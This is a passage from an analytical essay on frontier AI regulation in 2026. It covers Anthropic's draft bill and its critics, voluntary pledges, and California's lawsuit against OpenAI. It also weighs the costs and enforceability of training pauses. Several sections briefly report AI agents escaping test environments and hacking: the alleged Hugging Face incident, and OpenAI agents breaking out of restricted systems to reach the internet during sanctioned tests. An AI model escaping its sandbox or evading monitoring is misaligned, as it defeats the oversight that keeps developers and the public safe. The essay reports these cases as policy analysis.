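The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Bullock found it "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing more than other frontier companies had. He preferred the bill's rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought the bill was weaker than that act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, at a time when political support for safety rules had grown. Hashim also credited the draft with good provisions on security and on automated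 AI research.

They disagree partly about what to compare the draft with. The draft would add federal duties where none exist, so it looks like progress to a member of Congress who expects no other bill to pass. But it could be a step backwards for someone in California, where the state can already enforce SB 53 and ask its own courts for an injunction.

### The fear that officials will abuse the power

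Anthropic had a recent reason to fear a broad power to stop models. The June 2026 export control directive barred only foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models, but the company took both offline for everyone. It cut off access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

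Despite his criticism, Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit these powers. A president who disliked a company could easily abuse them. Officials might not even have to issue an order, because a company that could lose its main product overnight has good reason to do what they ask.

Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. The government has already shown that it can take a model down first and argue about it later, so he would rather have a formal procedure that allows a quick court challenge than another improvised directive.

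A rough calculation shows why speed matters. Larkspur earns $600 million a year, or about $1.6 million a day, so a mistaken ten-day suspension would cost it about $16 million in revenue. If the model might cause a $5 billion disaster in that time, suspending it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above about 0.3%. The calculation leaves out the harm to Larkspur's customers and the damage officials could do by threatening suspensions they never order.

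The FRONTIER Act's emergency order is closer to what Mowshowitz wants, but it would not have helped Anthropic much in June. The company's models were unavailable for 19 days, and a provisional order can last 45 days without a court reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, but a judge could also protect companies by reviewing each suspension within a few days. That would limit abuse without requiring Commerce to prove an imminent catastrophe before acting.

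The draft might also not have prevented the June directive. It bars agencies other than Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino says it doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Anthropic would have made the safety power very hard to use while leaving in place the power the government had used against the company.

### The promise to revise

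Cimino replied to the critics within days. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He said Anthropic would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also accepted that the bar for blocking a model can't be so high that nobody uses the power, and said Anthropic was still working on how to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

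On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in enough detail to compare with the October draft:

| | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Registered evaluators without a licence | A government body, or third parties with government approval |
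| When officials can stop a model | Imminent risk above 50 people or $1 billion | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards that fall short of the standard for the model's abilities |
| What they can stop | Release and internal use | Release, training and internal use |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | Federal law sets a minimum, and states can go further in many areas |

Amodei also wants a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take due care.

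These principles answer most of the objections to the draft and would still apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a targeted law can evidently be much stricter than the October text. But Amodei calls them an early outline, and a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" could become a strong or weak rule in a bill. Representative Greg Casar responded that laws are better than blog posts and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

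Anthropic's lobbying has also been mixed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the company supported a state AI safety bill that OpenAI objected to. In the US Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted compulsory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relies on unnamed sources who spoke to Punchbowl. If that account is accurate, Anthropic was asking for more transparency and less enforcement, much as it did in its own draft.

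### Promises that companies can withdraw

Without a strict law, the public depends on companies' own commitments. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the pledge disappeared just when competition made keeping it a disadvantage. Anthropic had predicted this kind of pressure five months earlier, when it argued for SB 53 on the grounds that companies without a legal duty could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes.

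SB 53 was in force by February, but it doesn't require companies to promise a pause, and a developer that included such a promise in its framework could later remove it. A law that set the conditions for a pause would prevent this, regardless of how many companies it covered.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

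Even if each of the six companies has a 90% chance of keeping its promise for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all six do is only 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In practice the decisions are probably linked, since a company that sees a rival break its promise has more reason to break its own.

Voluntary action can still have some value. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It will also test a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. This waiting period is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. A company that worries about its rivals may accept a much longer delay if everyone else has to do the same.

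### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and California does not appear to have announced a fine under it. The state's main case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

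Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so the state could still use SB 53. But under the older laws, the state doesn't have to show that an incident met SB 53's definitions before arguing that OpenAI endangered people.

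The fines Bonta seeks are small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation, so the 80 or more incidents that the state alleges would cost OpenAI about $200,000 if a court counted each as one violation. Courts can count in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled. More importantly, Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

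OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The case also shows how much an investigator depends on the company. OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to the complaint as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If that is true, the decision to drop compulsory audits from SB 53 has already made the investigation harder, because an auditor's report could have given the state an independent account of OpenAI's monitoring. A year before the lawsuit, Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Bonta's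 office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for more technical work.

Europe has even less of a record to judge. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months, and it does not appear to have announced a fine. Four months is a short time to investigate a large company, so the lack of fines is weak evidence that the rules are lenient.

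### A hiring law that few employers seemed to follow

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to choose job candidates. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

In a 2024 study of the law, *Null Compliance*, Wright and co-authors had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

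The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can override a human decision. A New York employer that scores CVs with Siftwell needs an audit if the score counts for 51% of the decision and an interview for 49%, but not if each counts for half. The employer decides whether the rules cover its tool and doesn't have to tell anyone, so an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and co-authors call this "null compliance".

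Weak enforcement made things worse. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

The low fines and weak inspections could have undermined any law, but targeting itself caused part of this failure. The duty to audit depended on how each employer used the tool, which only the employer knew. A law that required every employer to audit every hiring tool would have made a missing audit easy to spot, but it would have cost much more in total.

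A cheaper remedy would be for the city to require every employer above a certain size to state publicly whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it claims to be exempt, why. This mild blanket rule would support the targeted one, and a false statement would itself be a violation. The EU's AI Act similarly requires companies to register systems that they have exempted from the high-risk category.

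Frontier laws have less of this problem because they could cover only a few companies, most of them well known. The problem could grow as more companies pass the compute thresholds, since developers often keep their training figures secret. Outsiders would have trouble telling a developer that wrongly decided its model was just below 10²⁶ operations from one that decided correctly, because neither would publish anything.

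## What blanket rules cost and whether they can be enforced

A pause on every large training run would leave companies little room to argue about exemptions. Opponents object that the public would lose the benefits of better AI, that developers would find ways around the rule, and that countries that ignored it would take the lead. No government has imposed such a pause, so most of the evidence comes from rules that only partly resemble it.

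### What Italy lost when it blocked ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data used to train the chatbot. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and Italians regained access in late April. The ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries.

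Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by tracking more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. On a typical day, about 24 in 1,000 users who belonged to a company or other organisation published a release, meaning a version of a program ready for other people to install. The ban reduced this by about 12 in 1,000, or half, on its first two working days, but the effect then disappeared. There was no significant change in broader measures of activity or among users without an organisation.

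The two economists have since replaced the paper that reported the 50% fall. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban began and four after. They found no significant overall change in output, although Italians closed fewer reports of bugs and other problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because they no longer had to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

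*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over four months rather than four days, using 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, with the largest losses among beginners, and reduced the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The longer period makes the study a better guide to a lasting ban, but more things unrelated to ChatGPT could have changed in Italy during that time.

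Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. Google scores searches for a topic on a scale where its busiest day is 100. On the first working day of the ban, the score for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the ban. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by roughly a tenth that week. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, also remained available, so a ban on all of them would probably have hurt programmers more.

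But Italy took away a tool that people were already using, much as Anthropic did when it took Mythos and Fable offline for 19 days in June 2026. A pause on training would let programmers keep the models they have, and they would lose only the improvement from the next model. That loss could be large if AI is improving quickly, but the Italian studies can't measure it.

### What a privacy law did to apps

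The Italian authority was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR made app developers ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising. Developers also had to let customers see, correct and erase their data, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* explains.

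Janßen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using an economic model, they estimated that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

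Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps the law drove out. The Italian studies could use France to estimate what would have happened without a ban. Without such a comparison, if Google had removed old apps from its store in 2018 for its own reasons, the study's estimate would have wrongly included them among the apps driven out by the GDPR. NBER notes that European apps also became less intrusive, a benefit of the law that a count of apps leaves out.

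The GDPR applies to anyone who handles personal data, including a student who writes an app at home, so it is a reasonable comparison for a universal AI licence, which every start-up would need. It is a poor comparison for a pause on training above 10²⁵ operations, which would directly stop only a few developers. Such a pause might put hardly anyone out of business, but thousands of companies that build products on those developers' models would have to wait for better ones. App developers could also stay in the market by complying with the GDPR, but no compliance work would let a developer train above the threshold during a pause.

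### What frontier laws cost to follow

A legislator deciding whether blanket rules are too expensive would also want to know what the targeted alternative costs, but no independent estimate appears to exist for SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest is *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* discusses official estimates for Californian privacy rules and a federal rule on AI reporting. It warns that the costs could run into billions of dollars across the economy, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". It also describes an interesting experiment in which three chatbots were asked to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work, though this doesn't measure the hours compliance actually takes.

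*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that one safeguard, OpenAI's new system for monitoring models, adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If Larkspur, the imaginary developer, spent $50 million a year running agents in training and tests, the same monitoring would cost it about $10 million a year, or 1.7% of its revenue. A pause could easily cost Larkspur more, because the company would still be paying for staff and chips that it couldn't use for training.

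### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026:

| Company | When | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Summer, announced on 31 August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the training |
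| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November to January | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

The dates and scope of the pauses come mainly from the companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its summer pause, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI on the September pause. Anthropic also recently suspended the public release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

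In October, before announcing its winter delay, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had put off the main training of a new model for more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that the company did this to better protect its model weights from theft. It is unclear whether this was a separate delay or an early stage of the same one.

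Both companies kept working on other things. OpenAI wrote that its summer pause "did not halt all research", and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that work on customer products continued. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that PauseAI campaigns for a far broader and longer pause than either company's.

Still, the pauses show that a developer can stop part of its training and use the time to find and fix security flaws. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Amodei said the winter delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't fully check such claims. METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses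 at OpenAI in a separate review but had not verified the company's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The pauses are much weaker evidence of what a legal pause would cost. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Anthropic warned in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Each company also chose what to pause, when and for how long, so it could avoid the most expensive interruptions. A government might choose a worse moment, or continue the pause after a company had fixed its problems.

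A legal pause would be easier on companies than a voluntary one in one respect, because their domestic competitors would have to stop too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing AI development means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her remarks but doubts that market pressure will let them take that time. Anthropic distinguishes one company's decision to slow down from an industry-wide slowdown, which it says outsiders should be able to verify. The events of 2026 provide no evidence on whether companies would obey a compulsory pause, because nobody tries to evade a pause they have chosen themselves.

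### How inspectors could check a pause

A programmer can get around a ban on a website in minutes, but a large training run is much harder to hide. The computation available for a run is:

*number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds*

The chips that many AI companies use can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. With cooling and other equipment, they might draw 14 megawatts, more than 10,000 American homes use on average.

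An inspectorate could look for such a run in several ways:

- **Chip records.** Manufacturers would report every sale of an advanced AI chip, and owners would register where each one was. Inspectors could then search for chips that had gone missing.
- **Visits to data centres.** Inspectors would count the chips, then compare the electricity they had used with the work in the operator's logs. A chip that is officially idle shouldn't be drawing full power.
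- **Reports from cloud providers.** Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify large customers and report anyone who rented enough for a prohibited run.

Each check has to be very thorough. If a country's records showed 500,000 chips and inspectors found 480,000 (96%), the missing 20,000 could still finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell what the chips they found were doing, because companies use the same chips to train models and to answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning involves producing huge numbers of answers, so much of that training looks like answering customers. To tell training from customer use, inspectors might need access to code and data that companies consider trade secrets. A developer could also rent 2,500 chips from each of four cloud providers under different names. Training across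 several sites is slower and more difficult, but the providers would notice only if they compared customer lists.

American export controls show how hard chips can be to track. Lau and colleagues recount that in November 2026 the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. The department had investigated the company for months before passing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce also had to issue a rule in November about a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia, which made many of the chips involved, now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A pause would need this check, among others, but only some providers have to do it, and a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing.

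More efficient training methods weaken the compute threshold and also make blanket rules harder to enforce. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a job that needed 10,000 chips would need only 1,250 three years later. Those chips would draw less than 2 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

### Developers who don't stop

The best open-weight models are probably only months behind the leading closed ones. A pause would keep the most capable systems from getting better, but it would do little about misuse of models people have already downloaded.

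Opponents worry even more about other countries. Raus doubts that China would obey an international ban, and argues that a ban only in the United States would leave the country vulnerable while companies like DeepSeek kept improving. President Trump also sees the industry as critical to global competition, according to the Associated Press.

This argument gets stronger as the pause gets longer. If American developers were six months ahead, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have used up about 6% of that lead. A year-long pause could use up all of it and leave them six months behind. They might lose less than this, because developers who are catching up often copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' answers, and so would progress more slowly if the leaders stopped.

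How much a lead in AI protects Americans also depends on the danger. If they mainly fear another country's hackers, better models are valuable for defence. If they fear that a developer will lose control of its own system, a lead protects them much less, because that system could be American.

Raus is concerned about defence in particular, but a pause on training would let defenders keep using the models they have. While OpenAI's training was paused in September, its existing agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The problem would come later, if attackers abroad obtained better models than defenders had.

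The United States also has some influence over how fast other countries can develop AI. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips working together could in theory perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight hours. For a pause to work, the American government would have to stop approving such sales, and China might respond by making more of its own chips.

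### Two earlier restrictions on research

Governments have stopped dangerous or objectionable research before. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading among mammals. It asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. In December 2017, it lifted the pause and replaced it with expert review of individual proposals.

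The Sanders–Casar bill would follow a similar path for AI, from a pause to case-by-case permission. The virus pause also shows that a temporary restriction can end, although it lasted more than three years. But it depended on most of the scientists needing government money. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so the government would need a legal prohibition. Chips are the closest equivalent to research grants, since developers need them and only a few companies make the best ones.

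Many countries also prohibit human reproductive cloning. Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has proved that a cloned child was born anywhere. A ban can therefore last without every country taking part.

However, cloning a person is dangerous for the child and offers little profit and no military advantage, so hardly anyone has a reason to try. The most capable AI models could be worth billions of dollars, and armies want them. Cloning is also easier to define. A court can establish whether someone implanted a cloned embryo, but to enforce a superintelligence ban it would have to compare a system's abilities with people's. British law does offer supporters of an AI ban some encouragement, because it banned reproductive cloning but still allowed licensed research on cloned embryos. Legislators could similarly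 prohibit the most dangerous AI and leave other research alone.

### Weighing the cost against irreversible harm

Supporters of a pause reply that the losses it causes are mostly temporary, while a catastrophe could be permanent. This is a good reason to accept large losses, but whether a particular pause is worth them depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the pause would reduce that risk.

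Imagine that a one-year pause costs $300 billion and that the disaster would cost $50 trillion, less than half of what the world produces in a year. The pause pays for itself if it reduces the chance of disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points. If every developer obeyed, safety researchers would use the year well enough to remove a fifth of the risk:

| Chance of disaster without a pause | Share of dangerous development that stops | Reduction in the chance | Is the pause worth it? |
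|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All of it | 2 percentage points | Yes |
| 10% | A quarter | 0.5 percentage points | No |
| 1% | All of it | 0.2 percentage points | No |

Evasion matters so much because it reduces the benefit of a pause but not the cost. Developers who obey the law still have to stop, even when others don't. Someone who thinks the disaster could be human extinction would put the loss far above $50 trillion. At ten times that amount, the pause would be worth it in all three cases.

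Higher stakes don't always favour a pause, though. A pause could increase the chance of disaster if careful developers stopped and careless ones overtook them. In that case, the worse the disaster, the stronger the case against pausing. People who agree that AI could kill everyone can therefore disagree about a pause if they have different views on who would keep developing AI.

They may also disagree about timing. A one-year pause gives researchers 50% more time to prepare if dangerous systems are two years away, but only 5% more if they are 20 years away, and in that case researchers may not yet know what to prepare for. If factories keep making chips during the pause, developers could restart with much larger training runs and quickly make up some of the delay.

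People have good reason to support a pause now if they expect dangerous AI within a few years, think safety researchers will use the time well, and believe inspectors could find most large training runs. If they doubt that other countries would stop, they have a better case for working on chip records and inspections over the next few years, since a later pause would need both anyway.
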